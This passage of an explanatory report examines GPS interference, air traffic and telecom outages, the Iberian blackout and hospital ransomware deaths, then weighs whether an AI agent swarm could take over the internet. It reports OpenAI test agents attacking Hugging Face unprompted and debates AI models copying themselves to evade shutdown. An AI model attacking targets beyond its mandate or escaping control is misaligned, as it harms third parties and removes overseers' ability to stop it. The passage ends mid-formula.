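The fault also suggests an exception to the rule that a software attack can't falsify satellite signals. A mistake in the ground software put bad data into real signals worldwide, without a separate transmitter. An intruder in the same control system might be able to do something similar. But that US military system is far harder to reach than a company's time server, and no public report describes an intruder changing what GPS satellites broadcast.

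### Interference with aircraft and ships

Interference with satellite navigation is now routine near several wars. Events in which aircraft lost their GPS signal have increased by 60 percent since 2023, according to flight data that airlines share with IATA, their trade association. Careen, who heads IATA's safety work, reports the increase in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* and notes that the effects often reach ordinary routes outside the conflict zones.

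The trend differs between regions. Latvia's air traffic company recorded 26 GPS disruptions in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). It recorded 848 in the first ten months of 2026, down 27.7 percent from the same period in 2025. The company thinks the disruptions are probably linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The fall in Latvia is compatible with the global increase IATA reports, because IATA measures that increase from 2023.

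Neither set of figures measures the number of attackers, because one transmitter can disturb many flights. On 9 November 2026, a suspected jammer affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby countries (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). A count of lost signals may also miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can appear to have a good signal.

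Pilots who lose GPS can normally continue with other equipment. Inertial systems estimate the aircraft's position by measuring its movements, and radio beacons on the ground provide its direction or distance from the beacon. Latvia's aviation regulator told LETA that GPS interference affects normal operations but does not endanger flights, because aircraft use several systems.

Spoofing can give an aircraft a false position or altitude, which can trigger a ground-warning command to climb when there is no mountain nearby. Crews who get repeated false alarms may switch the system off or hesitate when an alarm is real. False time can also upset other systems on board, sometimes after the plane has left the affected area. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase plan to reduce such effects on Boeing aircraft, using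 software that records each symptom and where the plane was at the time.

In the most serious recent case, a small medical plane hit a mountainside in New Mexico before dawn on 14 May 2026, killing all four people aboard. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that the American military was jamming GPS in the area and had warned pilots to expect it. Experts said the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. Investigators have confirmed that the jamming disrupted the plane's GPS, but they won't give a cause for the crash until 2027. It's too early to attribute the deaths to jamming, but the case shows that a working backup on the ground doesn't guarantee a safe landing.

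Early reports of GPS jamming can overstate what happened. On 31 August 2025 a plane carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, approached Plovdiv in Bulgaria. The Commission said the plane's GPS had been jammed, and newspapers reported that it circled for an hour while the pilots used paper maps. Flight-tracking data showed a delay of about nine minutes and a good GPS signal throughout. Bulgarian officials said the plane landed with ground-based navigation aids.

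Ships are vulnerable to satellite signal interference in two ways, because a ship's receiver supplies both the position shown on the crew's electronic chart and the position the ship broadcasts so that others can avoid it. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted about 970 ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Gulf.

Two accidents that year are often cited as consequences of GPS interference. In May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and maritime analysts blamed false GPS positions. In June two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided in an area of heavy interference near the Strait of Hormuz and caught fire. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference alone rarely explains a collision, because a crew can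 also check its position by radar, compass bearings on landmarks or looking out of the window. But interference removes a safeguard, which matters most at night, in crowded water or when the crew trusts the screen too much.

Radio attacks can also affect communication between pilots and controllers. Ordinary air traffic voice radio cannot verify who is speaking, so someone with a suitable transmitter can pose as a controller or block the channel. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that attacks on aviation communications have delayed flights and put safety at risk. It concludes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, needs to do more to prevent them.

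### The flight-notice failure of 2023

Controllers track aircraft by radar and talk to pilots by radio. Many of the radar and radio sites are far from the control room, and a telecommunications network connects them to the controllers. Other systems distribute flight plans, weather and safety notices. If one of these systems fails, controllers can keep planes on the ground while they guide those already in the air to a landing.

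On 11 January 2023, the US system that distributes flight notices failed. These notices warn pilots about closed runways, broken lights and other hazards, including military jamming. Radar and radio still worked, but crews need the notices before they take off. The FAA supplied the information by telephone overnight, but this became impractical as the morning's flights began, so the agency stopped domestic departures nationwide for about an hour and a half. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and delayed roughly 10,000.

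The FAA found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with its backup. It found no evidence of a cyberattack or malicious intent. The backup offered little protection because the error happened during work that connected the two. An intruder with the contractors' access could presumably have deleted the same files with very little knowledge of aviation.

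### The nationwide grounding of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the network that carries radar and radio became unstable. Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reproduces the FAA's account that a flood of data began disrupting air traffic facilities at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. It affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, as well as several of the facilities that guide planes near airports. The FAA halted departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. This was one of several large technology failures that week, and officials have not linked them.

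About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies stayed in service, so controllers could still track and talk to planes. Airlines and other operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the grounding. Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) calls the grounding the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

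The FAA said of the nationwide ground stop that it had "no indication that this was a cyberattack". Ryan (2026) reported that day, in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, that the agency had also ruled out SMART, its new AI system. The FAA stated that SMART collects data but does not feed the air traffic control system.

The official cause is a misconfigured router. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told the Senate on 2 December that L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the network, was installing the router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The router's configuration created a data loop that overwhelmed the network.

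Others involved describe the failure somewhat differently. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford testified that technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. On 13 November a technician had trouble again because of an undetected fault in the main fibre-optic line, but "ultimately forced it through". The flood then spread over a backup copper line. L3Harris instead blamed two incompatible types of router. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the company's view that a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the conflict worse.

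These accounts agree on the place and the flood, and differ mainly over who or what to blame. Each side has an interest in its own version. The FAA blamed its old network rather than its modernisation programme, and Duffy then asked Congress for much more money for that programme. But the trouble began when L3Harris installed a new router, and L3Harris said the move to fibre contributed. None of these differences is evidence of an intruder, and the detailed explanations given in December make a hidden attack less likely than it might have seemed on the day.

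The flood was small by internet standards. The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, which a single ordinary computer could generate. A botnet of home devices could produce far more, but it could not send that traffic into a private network unless the attacker first found a way in, most likely through the FAA, L3Harris or another contractor. AI agents have shown that they can steal logins and move through company networks, but nobody has reported one reaching the network that carries American radar data.

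Engineers ended the flood by cutting off two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. They then disabled the router function that had spread it, both at those sites and on about 60 similar routers, which should stop the same fault from recurring. A deliberate attack could take longer to fix, because an intruder might restart the flood from a third site or lock engineers out of the routers. Even then, controllers would probably ground flights first and accept the cancellations, as they did in November.

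### Backups and how far they reach

Aviation has the most complete set of backups, because it used ground-based navigation before GPS existed. Beacons give direction (VORs) and distance, and instrument landing systems guide planes down to the runway. An inertial system needs no outside signal, but its position estimate can drift by a mile or two an hour, so it is more useful for crossing an area of interference than for finding a runway in fog.

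Some countries are removing beacons to save money. The FAA's plan keeps nearly 600 VOR beacons, about two-thirds of the original network, so that a plane that loses GPS over the mainland United States can still find a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. Careen argues that governments should keep ground-based systems until equally robust replacements exist. In 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because the airport's approaches depended on GPS and had no ground-based alternative. Flights resumed after the airport introduced an approach that used ground stations.

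Backups for time are less consistent. A network operator can install atomic clocks, which can keep the network synchronised for days or weeks without satellites, or distribute time by fibre from a central clock. Large operators commonly do some of this, but a small company may have only a GPS receiver and a basic quartz clock. Receivers that use several satellite systems would have had another source of time during the January 2016 GPS fault. Such receivers help less against jamming, because the systems use similar frequencies and one jammer can block them all.

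Another option is eLoran, which sends time and position signals from powerful transmitters on the ground. Its signal is far stronger than a satellite's and uses a very different frequency, so a GPS jammer doesn't affect it. A company testing eLoran during the 2016 fault had no timing problems, according to GPS World, though the service's future was already uncertain. In 2018 the US Congress called for a land-based backup to GPS timing within two years, but no national system was operating by the deadline. Britain has since announced plans for a national eLoran service, and China has built its own land-based timing network.

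Digital signatures can make spoofing harder. In July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites began an operational service that lets receivers use these signatures to verify that navigation data is genuine. The service doesn't prevent jamming, and receivers need suitable software to use it. Airlines can't adopt it as quickly as phone makers because regulators have to approve new aircraft equipment.

Protecting a mast against radio attacks can leave it more exposed to hackers. If it gets its time by fibre instead of from a faint satellite signal, it depends on time servers and routers that an intruder might reach from another continent. Keeping both sources and comparing them is safer than replacing one with the other, provided that a local clock can keep time long enough for engineers to find out which source is wrong. The good quartz clock in the table would give them about four hours.

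## What such failures do to people

Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, lost much of its mobile network on 8 July 2026 because a clock had the wrong date. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), a review that Telstra commissioned, traces the outage to a time server in Melbourne. Technicians replaced the server's housing overnight. When the server restarted, its GPS card gave a date in 2006, because nobody had installed the supplier's fix for a known fault. Comparing several time servers would normally have exposed the error, but Telstra's servers could also take the time from one another, so the false date spread until most of them showed it.

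At its peak, the fault affected 45 percent of Telstra's calls and data sessions, according to Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra’s nationwide outage*. A press release from The Nationals, an Australian opposition party, summarises what Telstra told the Senate. Errors affected 604 calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, and as many as 80,000 businesses had trouble with payment terminals. The fault also disrupted regional trains in Victoria for more than a day. Nobody seems to have been seriously harmed. Telstra checked on the Triple Zero callers and, when they didn't respond, referred them to the emergency services, who found no adverse outcomes, according to the Minister for Communications.

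An outage usually injures people indirectly, when someone needs help while it lasts and can't get it another way in time. Accidental outages are useful evidence of this harm, because a caller whose phone doesn't connect is in the same danger whether a technician or a hacker caused the fault. An attack could do more harm than an accident, though, since an attacker could choose the worst moment and interfere with repairs.

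| Case | Duration | People affected | Deaths | Fallback that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 (accident) | 26 hours | Over 12 million customers | One claimed in a newspaper; no known official finding | Older networks and some newer phones, for some callers |
| Optus, Australia, November 2023 (accident) | About 14 hours | 10.2 million customers | None publicly linked | Rival networks, for most phones |
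| Iberian blackout, April 2025 (accident) | About 10 hours | Over 50 million | Eight official; studies estimate about 150 more than expected in Spain | Hospital generators |
| Optus, Australia, September 2025 (accident) | Almost 14 hours | 605 emergency calls, of which 455 failed | Two linked | Rival networks and another Optus route, for 150 calls |
| Telstra, Australia, July 2026 (accident) | About 8 hours for most customers | 8.8 million phone users | None found | Many calls still connected; Telstra checked on failed callers |
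| Suisun City, California, August 2026 (attack) | Over six weeks for dispatch | About 30,000 residents | None reported | The county's dispatch centre |

### Emergency calls that don't connect

The outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone companies, began exactly four years before Telstra's. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, staff deleted a filter during an upgrade, and routing information then flooded the core routers and crashed them within minutes. Mobile and home services shared a core, so customers lost both.

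A mobile phone that can't find its own company's signal normally uses any other available network for emergency calls. Rogers' masts kept transmitting after its core network failed, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and their emergency calls failed. Some callers got through on the older 2G and 3G networks when the core briefly worked. Some newer phones switched to a rival network automatically. Customers could have forced other phones to switch by removing the SIM card, but Rogers didn't tell them this.

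During its outage, Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run Canada's 9-1-1 networks. American rules require a warning within 30 minutes of discovering such an outage. Rogers' staff relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send them rivals' SIM cards before they could talk to one another properly. Staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

Rogers also couldn't deliver public warnings to its mobile customers. Its cable television service was down, and most of its radio and television stations couldn't receive them either. Pelmorex, the company that distributes the warnings across Canada, learned of the outage from the news. Shortly afterwards it sent an alert for a town in Saskatchewan.

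In the newspaper opinion piece *Internal CRTC files show poor probe of Rogers outage*, law professor Malone (2023) wrote that "someone even died". There appears to be no official finding that the outage caused a death, and the regulator blacked out the success rates for 9-1-1 calls in the published review. The case therefore shows clearly how calls fail, but provides little evidence of how many people die as a result.

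Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, had a similar problem on 8 November 2023. When its network failed, its 4G and 5G masts shut down, so most phones could make emergency calls through a rival network. But its 3G masts stayed on, and some phones tried those and got only an error, according to ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024). Optus first reported 229 failed emergency calls, but two months later raised the figure to at least 2,697, according to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. The regulator counted 2,145 people who had tried to call. Optus never checked on nearly 370 of them, according to the consumer group ACCAN (2024).

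The second Optus outage affected far fewer people but did more harm. Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, a faulty firewall upgrade cut off emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, according to RNZ (2025), so most customers had no reason to complain. Five people told an Optus call centre that Triple Zero wasn't working, but staff didn't pass the warning on. The news agency AAP reports that Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem.

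Telstra answers Triple Zero calls for all of Australia, and its operators hadn't noticed that calls from Optus customers were missing. At about 2.20 p.m. Optus sent Telstra two text messages, one second apart. In the later message, Optus put the number of affected calls at about ten, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, but the true number was 455.

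Only 150 of the 605 calls connected. TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society, reports that 66 of those 150 went over rival networks and 84 over another Optus route. It calls the failure of so many phones to switch networks an unresolved problem.

The number of deaths linked to this outage fell as investigators learned more. Early reports gave four. The *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* by Chisholm, a senior communications official, gave three, and Information Age (2026) reported two. One of the original four was an eight-week-old boy in South Australia, but police there said the outage probably hadn't contributed to his death, because his grandmother had immediately reached Triple Zero on another phone.

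The communications regulator, ACMA, has since sued Optus over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties (ACMA, 2026). Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties for failures in the 2023 outage.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for about ten hours. Some people at first suspected a cyberattack, but the grid operator ruled one out the next day. An expert panel found that the immediate cause was excessive voltage (IENE, *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*, 2025), and its final conclusion was that many faults had combined (Maturana and Blackburn, *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*, 2026).

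*Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts from ambulance services, none of which had a plan for a blackout. Traffic signals went dark, which caused numerous minor crashes and slowed ambulances. Conflict monitors can't help when the lamps have no power. Most petrol stations couldn't pump fuel, and firefighters had to free many people from lifts.

Mobile masts kept working only as long as their batteries or generators lasted. Calls to 1-1-2, the European emergency number, could use any company's mast, but in some areas they still didn't connect. The ambulance service in Asturias, in northern Spain, received slightly fewer calls than usual, possibly because people couldn't reach it.

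Patients who relied on electrical medical equipment at home were in more immediate danger. Home oxygen machines typically have no battery, and portable ones run for two to eight hours on theirs, which was shorter than the blackout. Most oxygen patients also have a spare cylinder, but the size varies. Many patients went to hospitals, where generators kept essential equipment running. At least one woman died after her home ventilator lost power.

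Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four were from carbon monoxide or fire, the usual dangers of improvised heating, lighting and generators. These deaths thus came from attempts to cope with the power cut rather than from a failed call or a late ambulance.

Official counts can miss deaths in which a blackout played a smaller part, such as when a frail patient waits too long for a doctor. Researchers look for these deaths by estimating how many people would normally have died and subtracting that from the number who did. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and estimated 147 extra deaths over three days. The uncertainty range was from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so the excess could have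 been due to chance. Eleven of the 162 three-day periods they examined had a larger excess.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a range of 28 to 300, and found no clear rise in Portugal. Its model also allowed for temperature, public holidays and regional differences. Almost all of Spain's excess deaths came in the two days after the blackout, and women aged 85 or over accounted for more than half of them.

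Measured over the whole week, the Spanish excess shrank to 72 deaths, with a range that included zero. Some very frail people may have died a few days early, leaving fewer deaths later in the week. Ordinary variation in the later days could also have hidden a real effect. The two studies count the same Spanish deaths, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from two separate blackouts would be. The blackout probably killed more than eight people, but the evidence doesn't justify giving 167 as the toll.

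The weather was mild on the day of Spain's blackout, and a blackout in extreme heat or cold would almost certainly be more dangerous. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a rise of about 11 percent in deaths in Tokyo over the three days after a typhoon cut off power in 2019, though the effects of the storm are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

### The attack on Suisun City's dispatch system

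At about 5:45 a.m. on 7 August 2026, malware infected the computers of Suisun City, a California town of about 30,000 people. The city's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026) lists 911 routing and police and fire dispatch among the affected services. The city shut down its entire network to contain the malware and preserve evidence, so its response caused part of the disruption. It declared a state of emergency the next day.

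The city's dispatchers began taking calls through the Solano County dispatch centre and were still doing so on 22 September, more than six weeks later. Police officers and firefighters kept responding. The mayor thought the network might need several more months to recover fully, according to CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident*. The city has reported no deaths or failed emergency calls.

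This is the only confirmed attack in the table. Its fallback worked better than most, largely because the county's system was separate and still running. Investigators haven't publicly named the attackers or said whether they used AI. BOSSAI's agents had also broken into emergency-service providers, but no investigator has reported that they stopped a dispatch system. In March another Californian town, Foster City, had declared an emergency after a similar attack, according to KQED's *How Prepared Are We for Cyberattacks on Cities, Water Systems?* (2026).

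### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

The strongest evidence that cyberattacks kill people comes from hospitals. Most of it concerns ransomware, which is malware that locks files until the victim pays. In an attack, doctors may lose access to test results, drug records and monitoring screens, and the hospital may send ambulances elsewhere.

In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay studied attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. They focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because hospitals under attack often turn new patients away, and that change in who is treated could itself raise or lower the death rate. Normally about three in 100 Medicare patients died in hospital, but during an attack about four in 100 did. The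 researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in total.

That estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone whose ambulance had to travel further. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of hospitals near one that was under attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. There were few such patients (4.5 percent is about one in 22), so the true effect may have been much weaker. But a fall is plausible, because the neighbouring hospitals suddenly had more patients to treat.

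The evidence is mixed on whether the WannaCry worm, which disrupted English hospitals in 2017, increased deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links the attack to a higher index of hospital deaths that year. But a yearly figure is a poor way to detect the effect of a few days' disruption, and hospitals with old computers may have had other problems. Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared the week of the attack with normal weeks and found no significant rise in deaths.

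Single deaths are even harder to attribute. In 2020 ransomware at Düsseldorf's university hospital forced an ambulance to take a woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors later concluded that the delay hadn't changed the outcome. In London, King's College Hospital said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test during an attack the year before was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

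### A rough estimate of the danger

The number of people an emergency-call outage puts in danger can be estimated roughly as follows:

cases at risk = emergency calls per hour × hours × share that fail × share that are time-critical

A call is time-critical if a delay of minutes could kill the patient or cause lasting injury. Suppose a network that carries 685 emergency calls an hour fails for 10 hours, during which people attempt 6,850 calls. If half of those fail and 1 percent of the failed calls are time-critical, about 34 people are at risk.

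Official figures can replace most of these assumptions for the 2025 Optus outage. The 605 calls over 14 hours come to about 43 an hour, and 75 percent failed. No official figure seems to exist for the time-critical share, so the 1 percent in the table is still an assumption.

| Case | Emergency calls that failed | Cases at risk at 1 percent | Deaths linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3,425 | 34 | Not applicable |
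| Optus, 2023 | At least 2,697 | 27 | None known, but nearly 370 people never checked |
| Optus, 2025 | 455 | 5 | Two |
| Telstra, 2026 | 604 | 6 | None found |

The three real outages together had about 3,750 failed calls, an estimated 38 cases at risk and two linked deaths. These totals are too small and uncertain to give a reliable death rate. Some people called more than once, either because the first attempt failed or, as Rogers noted of its own outage, to test their phones. The 1 percent share used to estimate cases at risk may also be far too low. England's ambulance services put about a tenth of incidents in their most urgent category, though many of those patients would survive a short delay.

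A patient in a case at risk may still survive because the caller borrows a phone, a neighbour drives the patient to hospital, or the patient recovers anyway. Other patients would have died even if the ambulance had come at once. The expected number of extra deaths is the number of cases multiplied by the average amount the delay reduces the chance of survival. If that reduction is 10 percentage points, 34 cases mean three or four extra deaths. A few minutes' delay can reduce survival that much when the heart has stopped, but it makes very little difference in many other emergencies.

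The formula also leaves out everyone who is harmed without making a call, such as the people who died of carbon monoxide poisoning in the Iberian blackout, or a patient who was alone when their oxygen ran out. It is most useful for an outage like Optus's, where the phones failed and almost everything else worked.

### Why fallbacks fail together

The simplest fallbacks need no equipment from the failed company. South Australia Police's *Telstra outage* (2026) advised people who couldn't reach emergency services by phone to find another mobile phone or go to neighbours or local emergency services. This works well in a town where several companies have masts, but in much of rural Australia there may be no signal from another company and no neighbour nearby.

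Companies can make switching between networks more reliable by having a mast stop transmitting when it loses its connection to the core network, so that phones search for another network. After the 2023 outage, Optus improved its ability to shut down its 3G masts this way. Xona Partners advised Rogers to test emergency roaming under the same fault it had suffered. Emergency calls don't normally require proof that the SIM card is genuine, so the fault that stopped Kyivstar's customers from roaming wouldn't necessarily stop these calls.

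Backup batteries can keep phones working during a power cut, but how long they last varies between masts and between homes. Old copper telephone lines carried electricity from the exchange, but the fibre lines that replace them need power in the customer's home. A household can therefore lose its landline at once and its mobile signal a few hours later.

Paper records and spare radios help only if staff practise with them and managers can reach enough people to do the slower manual work. Some Spanish ambulance services still had older VHF radios that didn't rely on the mobile network, but staff rarely used them and many didn't know how. The services also struggled to call in off-duty colleagues because they had no alert system separate from the commercial phone networks.

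Each of these fallbacks depends on something else still working. Suppose a power cut takes down the network used by 1,000 people who need an ambulance, and nine in ten can reach help through a rival network. That leaves 100 who can't, but the number rises to 550 if the power cut has also disabled half of the rival's service. The rival's failure would have done these callers little harm if their own network had been working, but combined with the first failure, it leaves more than five times as many without help.

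The harm also grows after an emergency call connects. In Spain, failed traffic lights slowed ambulances while hospitals were taking in patients who normally managed at home. Slow roads and crowded emergency departments together strain an ambulance service more than either does alone, because each patient occupies a crew for longer and the next caller has to wait.

Warnings can fail in the same way. When water pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes, so utilities tell residents to boil what they drink, as some American utilities did after the attacks of summer 2026. If a Canadian town had needed to issue such a notice during the Rogers outage, an alert to mobile phones wouldn't have reached Rogers customers. Officials would have had to use other broadcasters, loudspeakers or door-to-door visits, which take longer, and people would have kept drinking the water in the meantime.

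Neighbouring places can share equipment and staff only if they aren't all in trouble at once. Solano County could take calls for Suisun City, a town of 30,000, for weeks. If the same malware had disabled the county's centre too, both the city's and the county's dispatchers would have needed somewhere further away to work. The French blood stores had a similar advantage in November because some of their units still worked.

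## Could one AI-driven campaign do all of this?

The boldest public forecast of an AI attack on many systems at once comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay appeared in September, so the period he named runs from March to September 2027, and it is too early to judge the forecast.

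Amodei gave two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's test agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. About 700 agents took part, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). Amodei infers that a more skilled swarm that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage, and that AI will soon have that skill.

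The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results, published after the essay, fit the first reason well. The second has also persuaded people outside Anthropic. The Associated Press article *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers increasingly found it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. But both reasons concern whether a swarm would be able and inclined to attack, not how it would take over the internet.

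Amodei's wording is also more careful than most of the headlines about it. He wrote about what a swarm could be capable of, which is a weaker claim than saying that one will do it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied within hours that he agreed about the need to slow down, but he doesn't mention a botnet in the reply as Franzen quotes it.

### The missing steps

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the forecast "not a credible warning". According to *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Martin objected that Amodei didn't explain how the swarm would break into so many machines, how the botnet would last, or how it would escape law enforcement.

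That is a fair criticism of the essay, but some of the gaps are easier to fill than others. Breaking in is the easiest to explain, since Mirai used factory passwords and the experimental AI worm generated its own attacks. It is harder to explain how the malware would last, because providers stopped Slammer by blocking its traffic and would presumably try the same against a new worm. Police also cut off four large botnets in March 2026, but a botnet that receives its commands through a blockchain would be harder to stop.

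All three of Martin's questions have partial answers, but nobody has combined them, least of all across the whole internet. Some states may be working on how to stay hidden. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, has described leaked Chinese documents about AI systems meant to move through defended networks undetected. The documents don't establish that such a system works.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the strongest models need what are in effect supercomputers, which are found almost only in data centres, so there is "a zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves out and run in the wild. Johnson contrasts this with a claim by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon told CBS News that humans couldn't unplug a frontier model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

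Tait's argument is the stronger one, because ordinary devices can't hold such a model. "Zero" is a slight overstatement, though, since a thief with the model's files and enough money could rent data-centre machines to run it. But a botnet doesn't need the strongest model on any of its devices. The experimental worm's model needed only one large graphics processor, which an attacker can rent or hijack.

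The Hugging Face swarm didn't have to escape from a data centre to do harm, because it ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for. OpenAI could switch those computers off once it knew what was happening, but it couldn't have switched off any ordinary malware that the agents had already planted elsewhere. The most defensible version of Amodei's worry seems to be that a swarm with a lot of legitimate computing power could work for a few days and leave behind a conventional botnet that could run without it.

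Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, makes the hardware argument in terms of money. A normal botnet costs its owner little to maintain, but a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut attackers off, and attackers who use an open model must pay for the computing power themselves. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Lee as calling this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

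The hacker who broke into about 100 companies for $5,000 gives a rough idea of how much cost limits an attack by AI agents. At $50 each, a million break-ins would cost $50 million, which a state could afford and most criminals couldn't, and a billion would cost $50 billion. These sums are illustrative, since a company website is harder to break into than a camera with a factory password, and prices keep falling. The limit also applies only while agents carry out the break-ins themselves. If they write a conventional worm instead, infecting the next million victims costs the attacker almost nothing.

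### Access, control and disruption

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who heads threat intelligence at SentinelOne, objects to this reasoning. He described it to Johnson as the idea that AI can hack everything, therefore control everything, and therefore kill everyone, and said these arguments "just don't add up". He thinks the incidents are serious, but complains that people are using them to support "doomer" arguments when companies should be strengthening their systems.

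The record supports him on the middle step, because investigators have found far more evidence of AI entering networks than of AI controlling the equipment behind them.

An attack could do serious harm without complete control, though. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, a security company, said swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Both work for companies that sell security products, but Madduluri's point about suppliers has a precedent. In 2017 Russian military hackers put the NotPetya wiper into an update for Ukrainian accounting software. The wiper spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about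 $10 billion.

NotPetya is usually cited as the costliest cyberattack so far. Losses in the "hundreds of billions" would be at least 20 times as large. That's a large jump, but not an absurd one for malware that reached many more companies and kept adapting.

Numa Dhamani of the mobile security company iVerify thinks taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible, because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies. Dhamani told Sabin that a more useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Only control of every network would count as taking over the internet, but a botnet on a hundred million devices or a week without service at three large providers would still be serious.

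A software-only campaign could plausibly reach internet providers, home routers and exposed industrial controllers, but conflict monitors would still limit what it did to road signals, and it couldn't jam satellite signals without a transmitter. However, an attacker might not need to hit every target separately. Telstra's faulty clock disrupted phones, payment terminals and trains on the same day because they all used the same network.

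British officials have warned of this kind of limited disruption. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), from November, predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and attributes the old weaknesses that AI can find to "tech on the cheap". Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reports that the head of MI6 told the world in December to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption". These forecasts are far more believable than a takeover. The NCSC forecast has arguably begun to come true, since hackers have already used an AI-generated script against Siemens controllers.

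### Why simple arithmetic misleads both sides

Sceptics often argue that a long attack has too many steps to succeed. The five conditions for a damaging attack, from getting in to powering the model, can serve as the steps. If each step has a 50 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

or about 3 percent. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

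The assumption that the steps are independent is the weak point, because a skilled attacker is likely to do well at every step and a stolen administrator's password may help with several at once. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. The average is still 50 percent per step, but the strong attacker completes all five steps 59 percent of the time and the weak one almost never does. The overall chance is therefore about 30 percent, nearly ten times the estimate that treats the steps as independent.

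Retries matter too. An agent that fails can try again, unless the failure gets it caught. If *p* is the chance of passing a step on one attempt and *d* is the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker expelled, the chance of eventually passing the step is

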